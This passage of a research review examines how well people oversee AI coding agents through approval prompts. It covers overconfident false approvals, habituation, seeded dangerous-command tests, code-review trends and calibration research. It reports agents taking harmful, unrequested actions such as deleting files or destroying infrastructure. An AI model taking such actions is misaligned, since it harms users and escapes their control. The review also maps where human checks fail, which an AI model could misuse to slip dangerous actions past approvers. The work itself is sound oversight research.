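With the old display, people were much less sure when they approved a wrong answer than when they approved a right one, so a team could have caught some wrong answers by reviewing low-confidence approvals again. With the new display, people approved just as many wrong answers but felt as sure of them as of the right ones, so a second review of low-confidence approvals would no longer have helped.

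With the new display, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds instead of 271, and nobody rejected a right answer. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, and average confidence from 4.17 to 4.60. A team that looked only at these averages would probably adopt the design.

With so few judgments, however, all of these effects are uncertain. Confidence in false approvals rose by 0.85 standard deviations, which is usually considered large, but the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, or from almost no change to an enormous one. The loss of discrimination is even harder to estimate because it is a difference between two differences. If every judgment is treated as independent, reviewers were 1.4 points more confident in right approvals than in false ones with the old display, give or take 1.0, and 0.1 points less confident with the new one, give or take 1.1. That is a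 fall of 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5. The real margin is probably wider, because the same 12 people made all the judgments.

The ticks plausibly raised reviewers' confidence. They followed the agent's account, so they could look as reassuring beside a wrong answer as beside a right one. One participant said the check mark made the system seem completely confident. Another accepted answers because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. But the experiment changed several parts of the display at once, so it can't show which of them raised confidence. A version with the same list and links but no ticks would test whether the ticks had an effect.

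### Judging an AI's assertions

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, to judge ten assertions each. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope that developers will check an AI's code by reviewing a few assertions instead of reading everything. The assertions in the study came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, and about half were wrong. Participants also saw the function that each assertion described and could assume that the function was correct. They rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

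One function returned the elements common to two lists, without duplicates. The wrong assertion required an element that appeared twice in the first list to appear twice in the result. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion recognised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

Across all the functions, participants recognised 74% of correct assertions and 49% of wrong ones. Their average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not they judged it correctly. Kaufman and colleagues found no link between experience and accuracy, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues found that better Python programmers fixed more defects.

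The 74% and 49% figures group judgments by whether the assertion was correct, which participants didn't know when they gave their ratings, so the same confidence at both rates doesn't establish a certainty asymmetry. A reviewer who can't tell correct items from wrong ones could approve three-quarters of them and report 50% confidence each time. If half of the items are wrong, half of her approvals and half of her rejections are right, so she is perfectly calibrated for both. Yet she judges 75% of the correct items correctly and only 25% of the wrong ones.

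Testing for an asymmetry between approvals and rejections requires grouping the judgments by verdict. Kaufman and colleagues don't present their results that way, but the verdicts can be worked out, because misjudging a wrong assertion means approving it and misjudging a correct one means rejecting it. With equal numbers of correct and wrong assertions, about 59% of approvals and 65% of rejections were right. That difference is much smaller than the one between 74% accuracy on correct assertions and 49% on wrong ones, and with roughly 700 judgments it could easily be chance.

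Participants spent an average of 123 seconds on a wrong assertion when they rejected it and 97 seconds when they approved it. For correct assertions, they spent about the same time either way.

A follow-up study, in which ten programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each, suggests how people used the extra time. In 18 of the 29 cases where they believed an assertion was wrong, they worked through an input that would make it fail. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a mistake and used the input to confirm it. They only occasionally tried to break an assertion that seemed right. If reviewers generally work like this, they test what they approve less rigorously than what they reject, even though they feel equally sure of both.

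### Explanations that leave something out

Kaufman and colleagues had set out to study explanations. Some assertions came with a plain-English comment and others with none. A comment could match the assertion exactly, add a requirement that the assertion didn't contain, leave one out, or do both. The team had preregistered a prediction that comments would help, but even comments that described the assertion exactly didn't reliably improve accuracy.

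Comments that left out a requirement misled participants the most. Participants judged 54% of assertions correctly with these comments and 63% with no comment, but their average confidence was higher with the comments (4.25 versus 3.99). The rise in confidence is statistically solid, but the fall in accuracy was significant only in comparison with exact comments. Kaufman and colleagues report no similar rise in confidence for the other two kinds of faulty comment, so the result doesn't apply to bad explanations in general. It is still worrying for approval gates, because a short description of a command will nearly always leave something out.

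Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found that an AI's explanations can change people's verdicts without changing their average confidence. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles, about 30% of which were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw three relevant passages, and a third saw an AI's explanation. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer, but they had asked it to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway.

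| | Whole article | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers approved | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

These figures imply that people with the AI explanation approved roughly 60% of the wrong answers, compared with about a quarter for people who had the whole article. Their overall accuracy was only five points lower, because they also rejected fewer right answers. About 79% of their approvals were correct, compared with 89% for the whole-article group, and about 90% of their rejections were correct, compared with about 78%. Average confidence did not reflect these differences. Confidence may have been too high for approvals and too low for rejections, but Irons and colleagues give only one average for each group.

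### Averages that mix the two verdicts

Averaging confidence over both verdicts can also make people look better at sensing their mistakes than they are. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer difficult medical questions with an AI's help. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. Participants who saw no information about the AI's uncertainty rated their confidence in their own answers at an average of 4.48 out of 5 when the AI was right and 4.08 when it was wrong.

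This drop is about twice as large as the difference Dissanayake and colleagues found, and it is good evidence that people noticed something. But it doesn't show that they were less sure of their false approvals. Participants agreed with 82% of the AI's right answers and 47% of its wrong ones, so the average for wrong answers includes many more rejections. If people feel less sure when they disagree with an AI, that average would be lower even if they were equally sure of their correct and false approvals.

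*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to an actual approval gate, and it has the same limitation. It recorded confidence in 960 decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions, but reports a single Brier score for each approval screen, combining approvals and denials. Separate scores for approvals and denials would test the certainty asymmetry more directly than any of the studies of finished work.

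### Approvals compared with rejections

That leaves two experiments in which approvals can be compared with rejections. Both measured confidence on rating scales, so neither shows how large the difference in overconfidence is. But if people are more confident in their approvals than in their rejections, and their approvals are less often right, then approvals are more overconfident under any reasonable conversion of the ratings to probabilities.

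The middle columns below show results from the experiments, where half of the items were wrong. The last two columns are projections for a workplace where 10% are wrong, assuming that people would catch errors and raise false alarms at the same rates as in the experiments.

| | Mean confidence: approvals | Mean confidence: rejections | Approvals right (50% wrong) | Rejections right (50% wrong) | Approvals right (10% wrong) | Rejections right (10% wrong) |
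|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent, old display | 4.58 of 7 | 3.27 of 7 | 67% | 87% | 95% | 42% |
| Web agent, new display | 4.74 of 7 | 4.23 of 7 | 69% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Assertions | about 4 of 5 | about 4 of 5 | 59% | 65% | 93% | 17% |

In the web-agent experiment, reviewers were more confident when they approved than when they rejected, but their approvals were less often right. This was true with both displays, and it is the clearest sign of such an asymmetry in any of these studies. However, the finding is based on 28 rejections by 12 people, and half the answers in the experiment were wrong.

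If only 10% of the items were wrong, rejections in the assertion experiment would be far more overconfident than approvals, because people were about equally sure of both verdicts. The projections for the web agent are too uncertain to show whether the same would be true there. The 42% for the old display depends on two false rejections, and the 100% for the new display depends on there being none among 24 right answers. A true false-rejection rate of 12% would be compatible with zero in 24 and would lower the 100% to about a third.

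These experiments can't show whether approvals are more overconfident than rejections at a particular workplace. The comparison between correct and false approvals carries over better, because it doesn't depend directly on how many items are wrong. The assertion experiment provides the strongest evidence that people feel equally sure of both, since it had the most participants and found almost no difference in confidence. Dissanayake and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The one exception, the old web-agent display, is encouraging because it suggests that reviewers can sense some of their own mistakes when nothing on the screen reassures them. In the other cases, reviewers usually saw something reassuring, such as a passed check, a row of ticks or a neat comment, and it could accompany wrong work as easily as correct work.

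### General overconfidence and the highest ratings

The evidence that reviewers are overconfident on average is weaker than the title of Kaufman and colleagues' paper suggests. Their participants judged about 61% of assertions correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, yet rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5. It would be surprising if most of them meant "61% sure" by that, but ratings on a 5-point scale can't rule it out.

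Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study may not have been grossly overconfident, even though they fixed only 39% of silent defects. Only a third of the tasks had a silent defect, so if participants handed in correct code for all the others, about 80% of their solutions were right. That is roughly what someone might mean by a confidence rating of 4 out of 5. In the web-agent experiment, people were right about three-quarters of the time and gave confidence ratings only a little above the middle of the scale, so general overconfidence isn't apparent there.

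None of the three papers reports how often approvals were right at each level of confidence, so they don't show whether the most confident approvals are the ones to recheck. But Kaufman and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check whether approvals that participants rated 5 for confidence were right more often than those rated 3 or 4.

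## Telling a confident approval from a habitual one

The reviewers in those experiments usually spent minutes on each item and knew that judging it was their job. Someone who works with an agent all afternoon may answer dozens of approval prompts in a few seconds each, and nobody asks how sure they are. Their approvals look decisive in the log, but some may not reflect any judgment about the action.

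### Four reasons for a quick yes

Suppose an agent asks a developer for permission to run `git push`, which uploads her latest changes to a shared server, and she approves within a second. She may have recognised a familiar command and quickly judged it safe. She may have pressed the key out of habit, as she had for the previous thirty prompts. She may have knowingly skipped the check to get on with her work. Or she may have made a reasonable bet that an agent with a good record was right again, and that she could repair any damage if it wasn't.

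The right way to fix an approval step depends on why the developer approved the command. A clearer description of the command could help a developer who misjudged it, but not one who never looks at the description. If approving was a reasonable risk, the step may not need fixing.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on a request, how many they approve per hour, how often they overrule the system and how many planted errors they catch. An evaluator can add a record of what the approver opened, and a confidence question straight after the answer. The four reasons should leave different traces:

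| Reason for the yes | Reading time | Evidence opened | Confidence, if asked at once | Seeded test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Longer for complicated or risky requests | Whatever the decision depends on | Varies between requests | Catches dangers she can recognise |
| Habit | Short, whatever the request | None | Often high, with little memory of the request | Misses even obvious dangers, especially after many prompts |
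| Wish to keep working | Shorter near a deadline | None, though she knows what to check | Lower, because she knows she didn't check | Catches more when she has time |
| Bet on the agent | Short unless the action is hard to undo | Little beforehand, more afterwards | High, because of the agent's record | Lets minor dangers through but stops drastic ones |

Stated confidence is weak evidence on its own, because someone who approves by habit has to make up a number when asked, and may well say 99% since the agent is nearly always right. Asking what the command will do reveals more. But either question interrupts the routine, so the evaluator should ask after only a small random share of approvals.

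Speed is also an ambiguous sign of habit. Participants in Yan's experiment who had to answer every request spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, yet they weren't approving everything automatically. Most allowed the assistant's unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

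Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, published in August 2026, shows how people respond when a routine series of prompts contains one they should refuse. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The experiment replaced one of each tester's ordinary prompts with a dangerous command, which was only text on the screen, so approving it did no damage.

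Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command and 910 approved it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This drop is consistent with habituation, but habituation during the session can't explain most of the mistakes, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. Some may have brought the habit from their own work. The drop may also have other causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the late group had more people who rush through prompts, it would have caught fewer dangerous commands even without habituation.

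*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a way to separate these causes. It divides a decision tool's effect on experienced users into an immediate effect, which the tool would have without earlier exposure, and a habituation effect, which earlier exposure adds. A similar experiment on approval gates could randomly assign people to see a dangerous command at the first prompt or the fifty-first, keeping the surrounding work the same. Any difference in catch rates would come from what happened between those prompts, which could include tiredness as well as habituation.

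The testers' mistakes probably weren't due to missing information. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's AI reviewer, the classifier, which blocked 937 of them, including 800 that testers had approved. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the version released in March judged actions from the user's messages and the agent's commands, without seeing the results of earlier commands. If the August version worked from similar information, the danger was usually recognisable from the request and its context. Grigorev's `terraform destroy`, by contrast, looked the same whether it was harmless or disastrous.

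Testers may still have had a good reason to approve. They weren't working on their own code or a real project, so a dangerous command couldn't damage anything they cared about. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved everything might therefore read prompts carefully when working on her employer's database.

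Anthropic's data from real sessions suggest that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. An AI model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work. Because these sessions had already raised suspicion, 6.3% isn't the rate for ordinary sessions.

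Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in manual approval doing badly. Willison found the case against constant approval convincing, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

The experiment also doesn't show how carelessness was spread across testers. A 13.6% catch rate could mean that about one tester in seven read every prompt carefully, or that every tester read about one prompt in seven. Choosing the right approvers would be very effective in the first case but nearly useless in the second. Telling the two apart requires several seeded tests per person.

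### High approval rates in ordinary use

Anthropic's March article reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and its August announcement reported 97%. Anthropic suggests that many users approve reflexively, but the approval rate alone can't establish this.

Suppose 1% of an agent's requests are harmful. A careful approver who refuses all of those and 2% of the harmless ones approves about 97% of requests. Someone who refuses 3% of requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only 3% of the harmful ones.

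Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which shows that they are willing to say no. A plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better one. A routine test command gives them much less to disagree with. So although users reject plans thirteen times as often as commands, this doesn't mean that they read plans thirteen times as carefully.

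Many users also give permission in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands. Over a longer period, 62% of users had turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

An evaluator shouldn't treat the broadest permissions as the most confident approvals. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked only 16 agent users about their habits, but 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and just three said they read prompts carefully.

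Other usage data fit better with approval as a reasonable bet than as a habit. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. If they had stopped paying attention, they should have interrupted less. They may instead have learned to watch the work and step in when something looked wrong. However, people who are still using a product after 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

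### Code reviewers who approve more over time

Habit and justified trust are also hard to separate in code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents in public software projects. They analysed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, divided into ten groups from the reviewers' earliest to their latest.

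| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points while comments on the code fell by 22%. The approval rates look low because most reviews contained only comments. Among reviews that approved the code or requested changes, approvals rose from about 71% to 88%.

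Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents were reliable. A growing workload may have led them to put off reviews and eventually approve. Or they may have got used to approving and stopped inspecting the code closely. Yu and colleagues favour the last explanation, mainly because reviewers wrote fewer comments. They argue that reviewers who had only gained trust would approve more often but inspect the code just as thoroughly.

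But the number of comments depends on the code as well as the reviewer. Reviewers often comment to point out a problem, so better code would receive fewer comments and more approvals even from reviewers who read every line. Better code could also explain the paper's finding that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most.

Approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The drop for human code helps rule out a general decline in reviewers' standards. But the rise for agents could also be due to better agents, since all four of the main agents in the study received updates that year.

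The paper has some evidence against that possibility. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller, so the later ones were not obviously easier to review. When Yu and colleagues modelled each reviewer's decisions, approval was more closely related to how many reviews the person had done than to the date. However, each reviewer's count rises over time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a measure of code quality. If the approved code contained fewer defects at the end than at the beginning, reviewers were right to approve more of it; otherwise, they were missing defects. Researchers could check by counting how often projects later had to repair or remove the approved code, or by planting similar defects in early and late reviews.

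Reading time would help too, but the study doesn't have it. The median delay between when a pull request was opened and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes the time the request spent waiting, so a reviewer who first looked at a request after thirteen hours and approved it in ten seconds would appear slow in the data.

Whatever the explanation, it doesn't apply to everyone. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

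### Why people stop reading

Security researchers studied inattention to prompts long before AI agents existed. Salerno and colleagues cite research on browser warnings and other security dialogues, which found that presentation affects how people respond and that repeated exposure can make people pay less attention. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors in China, cites work by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), who used brain scans to show that people habituate less to warnings whose appearance keeps changing. But this research concerned attention, and people can stop looking at a warning without becoming more certain that it is harmless.

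The comparison with agents is also imperfect. A browser typically shows a security warning because it has detected a possible problem, but an agent often asks permission for an ordinary step, so the approver has even less reason to expect danger. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people tend to make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and don't easily switch to careful analysis mid-task. Approvers are therefore least prepared to examine a request when the rare dangerous one arrives.

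Practitioners gave Salerno and colleagues several reasons for reading less. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and that this defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. A third said they had three hours to deliver some work, read none of the code and shipped it once a test worked. The first account sounds like habituation, but the other two describe people who knew what they were skipping.

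In the survey, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Both habits would be sensible if people really followed them. People may be less careful than they say, since Anthropic's testers mostly approved a clearly dangerous command, though the testers had less at stake.

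An approver may also learn very little from reading a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated security attacks or weaknesses that hadn't yet caused damage. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effects clear. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. A few reports involved both.

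One prompt asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. As with `npm test`, the user can't tell what the command will do without opening a file. In another example, a user asked the coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file, and Codex requested approval for a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. One of the answers the user could choose also let Codex use the replacement command again without asking. People who repeatedly learn nothing useful from prompts have a good reason to stop reading them, even if they aren't tired.

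These reports can't show how common each problem is. People post about deleted home directories, but hardly anyone reports that they read a prompt, refused it and lost nothing. In the 80 cases without prompts, each user made one decision to trust the agent, perhaps long before the action that caused the damage, and may have been quite unsure about it, so these cases can't be counted as 80 confident approvals of harmful actions.

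Showing fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful with the ones that remain. Yan compared three versions of the same simulated day:

| Who decided which actions needed a prompt | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needed one | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| An AI model | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The user, through rules set in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% |

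The first group did best, although it should have done worst if the number of prompts were the main cause of false approvals. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt numbers, because the versions differed in other ways and people in the last group saw only the actions for which their own rules required a prompt. It also covers only one short session, so it can't rule out fatigue over weeks of use. But it shows that people can approve many unwanted actions before they have had much time to form a habit.

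### Approving by habit without being overconfident

Someone can approve out of habit, miss every dangerous action and still not be overconfident. Suppose a tester approves 50 commands without reading them, and one is dangerous. She is right 98% of the time. If she says she is 98% sure of each approval, she is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because she is as confident about the dangerous command as about the safe ones.

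Another tester might read the dangerous command, misunderstand it and approve it with the same 98% confidence. The log would show the same verdict and confidence for both testers, but only the second tester formed a mistaken judgment about the command.

Anthropic's results therefore show that people often approve dangerous commands, but not how certain they feel when they do. The announcement reports no confidence ratings, so the 910 testers who approved may have been sure, doubtful or indifferent. The code-review data and the file reports also lack confidence ratings. None of these sources can show whether approvals are more overconfident than rejections, because every refusal of Anthropic's planted command was correct by design, and nobody has reported how many of users' refusals of ordinary prompts, which they refuse 3% of the time, were correct.

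An experiment like Anthropic's could fill much of this gap by asking testers, immediately after the dangerous command, what the command would do and how likely it is to be harmful. A tester who describes the command correctly but puts the risk at 2% has misjudged its consequences. One who also says 2% but can't describe the command was relying on habit or on the agent's record. A tester who approved the command but puts the risk at 40% knew she was taking a risk, and perhaps only wanted to get on with the work. Asking the same questions after a random selection of ordinary approvals and refusals would show whether people are less sure when they are wrong, and whether that differs between approvals and refusals.

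## Finding the actions on which confidence misleads

An agent can propose thousands of different actions, but an evaluator can test people's confidence on only a few, so it would help to know in advance which actions people are likely to approve wrongly and confidently. Psychologists have studied how well people's confidence matches their accuracy since at least the 1950s, and two of their findings, which come mostly from quiz questions, seem relevant. People tend to be most overconfident when questions are hard, and they are often wrong even when they say they are certain. Only the finding about certainty bears directly on confident approvals.

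### Hard questions and easy ones

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff drew attention to it in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?* (1977). *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes the experiments behind it. In each experiment, people chose between two answers and then gave the probability that they had chosen correctly, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty.

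Some of the tasks were nearly impossible. Participants judged whether small drawings were made by European or Asian children, or predicted from stock market charts whether the price would be up or down three weeks later. They judged 53% of the drawings and 47% of the charts correctly, which is close to chance, and their confidence was unrelated to which answers were right.

A little knowledge improved both accuracy and calibration. Two groups judged whether a European or an American had written each of ten samples of handwriting. Beforehand, one group studied ten similar samples labelled with the writer's origin, and the other studied similar samples without labels. The group with labels got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the other group, which got 51% right.

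On general-knowledge questions, the people who knew most were clearly underconfident about the easiest ones, and those who knew least were clearly overconfident about the hardest. Mixing easy and hard questions in one test might have caused this, so the researchers gave 48 new people a test of 50 hard questions and 45 others a test of 50 easy ones. The results were essentially the same.

Across 16 of these experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People noticed when a task was harder, and their average confidence followed accuracy closely (the correlation was 0.91), but it varied less than half as much.

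The effect is little help in finding confident false approvals, for two reasons. First, a question counts as "hard" if many people got it wrong, and nobody knows whether a proposed action is hard in this sense until someone has audited the approvals. Second, people can be overconfident on hard questions without being confident. An approver who is 65% confident about every difficult request and right half the time is overconfident by 15 points, but has made no confident approvals.

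### Wrong answers given with certainty

To learn about confident answers, researchers have to sort answers by how confident people said they were. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that in typical quiz experiments, people were right about 60% of the time when they said 70%, and about 75% of the time when they said 90%. They also report that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) found that answers people gave with 100% certainty were wrong about 20% of the time. The participants believed their stated confidence enough to bet money on it.

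People can be overconfident in the answers they feel certain about even on easy questions, where they are underconfident on average. Suppose an approver handles 100 easy requests. She is 100% sure about 50 of them and right about 45, and she is 60% sure about the other 50 and also right about 45. Her average confidence is 80% and her accuracy is 90%, so she is underconfident by 10 points overall, even though one in ten of her certain answers is wrong.

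*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) draws a related distinction between overestimating one's performance and having too much faith in the precision of one's beliefs. On easy tasks, people underestimate their performance instead, but excessive faith in the precision of their beliefs seems to be more persistent. An organisation that gives its approvers only easy requests therefore shouldn't assume that their certainty has become reliable.

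### How random error makes certainty look worse

Many of these confident mistakes may come from random error rather than a flaw in people's judgment. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and showed that the same answers could reveal overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on how the researcher sorted them. They attributed this to random error in people's judgments. For example, someone whose evidence supports 90% may say 80% one day and 100% the next.

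Suppose approvers make 400 decisions. On 200 of the decisions their true chance of being right is 70%, and on the other 200 it is 90%. The approvers sense these chances correctly, but the number they report is 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half.

| Reported confidence | Decisions | True chance of being right | Number right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
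| 60% | 100 | 70% | 70 | −10 |
| 80% | 200 | 70% for half, 90% for half | 160 | 0 |
| 100% | 100 | 90% | 90 | +10 |

Average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the approvers are unbiased on average. Yet they are wrong on 10% of the decisions they call certain. Every report of 100% comes from a decision that had a 90% chance of being right and whose reported confidence happened to be too high. If the evaluator grouped decisions by their true chance of being right instead of by reported confidence, the average report would be 70% in one group and 90% in the other, and she would find no overconfidence in either.

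Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tested a model of this kind on almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory. A random error of about 14 points was enough to closely reproduce the relationship between confidence and accuracy, including the wrong answers given with 100% confidence. They also point out that errors at the ends of the scale can go only one way, so someone who should say 100% can only err downwards. This alone would make people look about 6 points underconfident on questions that everybody gets right, and about 6 points overconfident on questions where they are guessing.

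The same objection applies to the question "How likely is it that this action is harmful?", which approvers answer on a scale from 0% to 100%. Juslin and colleagues note that on such a scale, you can't distinguish the effect of random error from real overconfidence. An evaluator can still separate them by asking the same people about the same requests a few weeks later, once they have forgotten their answers. In the example above, the decisions that people first rated at 100% would average 90% the second time. If people were really certain, they would say 100% again.

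### Trick questions

The objection is also about how researchers choose their questions. Quiz writers tend to prefer surprising facts, where the clues people normally rely on lead to the wrong answer. To avoid this, some researchers picked questions at random from a complete set, such as all pairs of German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Juslin and colleagues compared 35 sets of results from randomly chosen questions with 95 from questions chosen in other ways.

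| | Questions chosen in other ways | Questions chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Right answers | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence in points | 9 | 1 |

People were just as confident on the selected questions as on the random ones, but got fewer of them right. Because the random questions were easier overall, Juslin and colleagues also compared equally hard sets, in which people got 65% of the answers right. In those sets, overconfidence was 10 points for the selected questions and 5 for the random ones.

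The hard-easy effect also shrank on closer analysis. Suppose four groups of approvers are all 75% confident and would all be right 75% of the time in the long run. In a short test, two groups happen to get 80% right and two get 70%. The groups that got 70% seem to have had a harder test and to have been overconfident, though neither is true. To avoid this error, Juslin and colleagues adopted other researchers' method of using half of the data to measure how hard the questions are and the other half to measure overconfidence.

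In their own laboratory's data, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy before they corrected for this problem and for the ends of the scale. After the corrections, it fell by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. They warn that each correction depends on assumptions and that the errors may add up. An evaluator who ranks kinds of agent action by how often people wrongly approve them should still split the data in this way, or people will look more overconfident about the actions at the bottom of the ranking than they really are.

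Some researchers doubt that statistical effects fully explain overconfidence. Harvey (1997) concluded that some overconfidence remains when questions are chosen fairly, and argued that those who attribute overconfidence to random error use the word to mean something different from what psychologists had set out to explain. Sieck and colleagues (2007) also think the choice of questions is an incomplete explanation. They cite an experiment in which people became less overconfident after receiving feedback on a few especially hard questions at the start, perhaps because they expected more tricks.

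For quiz questions, the evidence that people are generally too sure is weak, but the evidence that they are wrong on a good share of their "certain" answers is much stronger. That may be all someone designing an approval step needs to know. If a tenth of the approvals that people call certain are wrong, skipping the second check on them lets through the same harm whether the cause is a bias or a slip in reporting. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the error is random, telling everyone to be less confident would make their average confidence less accurate. In the 400-decision example, it would be better to adjust the reports afterward, treating 100% as 90% and 60% as 70%.

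Random error also seems unlikely to explain all of the 20% error rate that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found, because people who said they were 100% certain would have had to believe, on average, that they were only 80% likely to be right. Trick questions could explain some of the rest, and they matter for an approval gate because an agent's dangerous actions can mislead people in the same way.

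### Faults that make an action look easy

Lichtenstein and colleagues' example of a deceptive question is whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Someone who has often heard potatoes associated with Ireland may answer quickly, confidently and wrongly. The question feels easy, and a person who found it hard would probably do better.

Approvers also depend on clues that are usually reliable, such as a familiar command, passing tests, a sensible reason from the agent, and thirty previous requests that were fine. All of these clues can be present even when an action has a hidden fault. Grigorev's `terraform destroy` had a plausible justification, but the file that made it disastrous was not on the screen.

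The difficulty of judging an action can be obvious or hidden. A 300-line change to a database in a language the approver barely knows looks difficult, so she may say she is only 60% sure, or ask a colleague. A two-word command with a hidden fault is at least as difficult to judge correctly, but looks easy. If this reasoning is right, approvers will be much more confident when they wrongly approve the command than when they wrongly approve the database change.

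The closest test outside computing comes from medicine. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013) gave 118 American doctors four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received information in stages, from the patient's history to test results, and rated their confidence in their diagnosis from 0 to 10.

| | Easier cases | More difficult cases |
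|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence (0 to 10) | 7.2 | 6.4 |

Accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, but confidence fell by less than one point out of ten. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests. This is worrying for an approval gate because people who feel sure don't look for the evidence that would correct them.

The study supports the idea that a very hard case can feel almost as manageable as an easier one. But it can't show that hidden difficulty was the reason, because it didn't compare hard cases that looked hard with hard cases that looked easy. It also used only four cases, chosen in advance for their difficulty, so the objection about trick questions applies to it. Diagnosis also differs from approval, because a doctor has to produce an answer from hundreds of possibilities, while an approver only has to say yes or no.

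Dissanayake and colleagues' results weakly hint at the same pattern. Participants were no less confident about a defect that almost nobody fixed than about one that half the participants fixed. With a dozen people per task, though, this could be due to chance.

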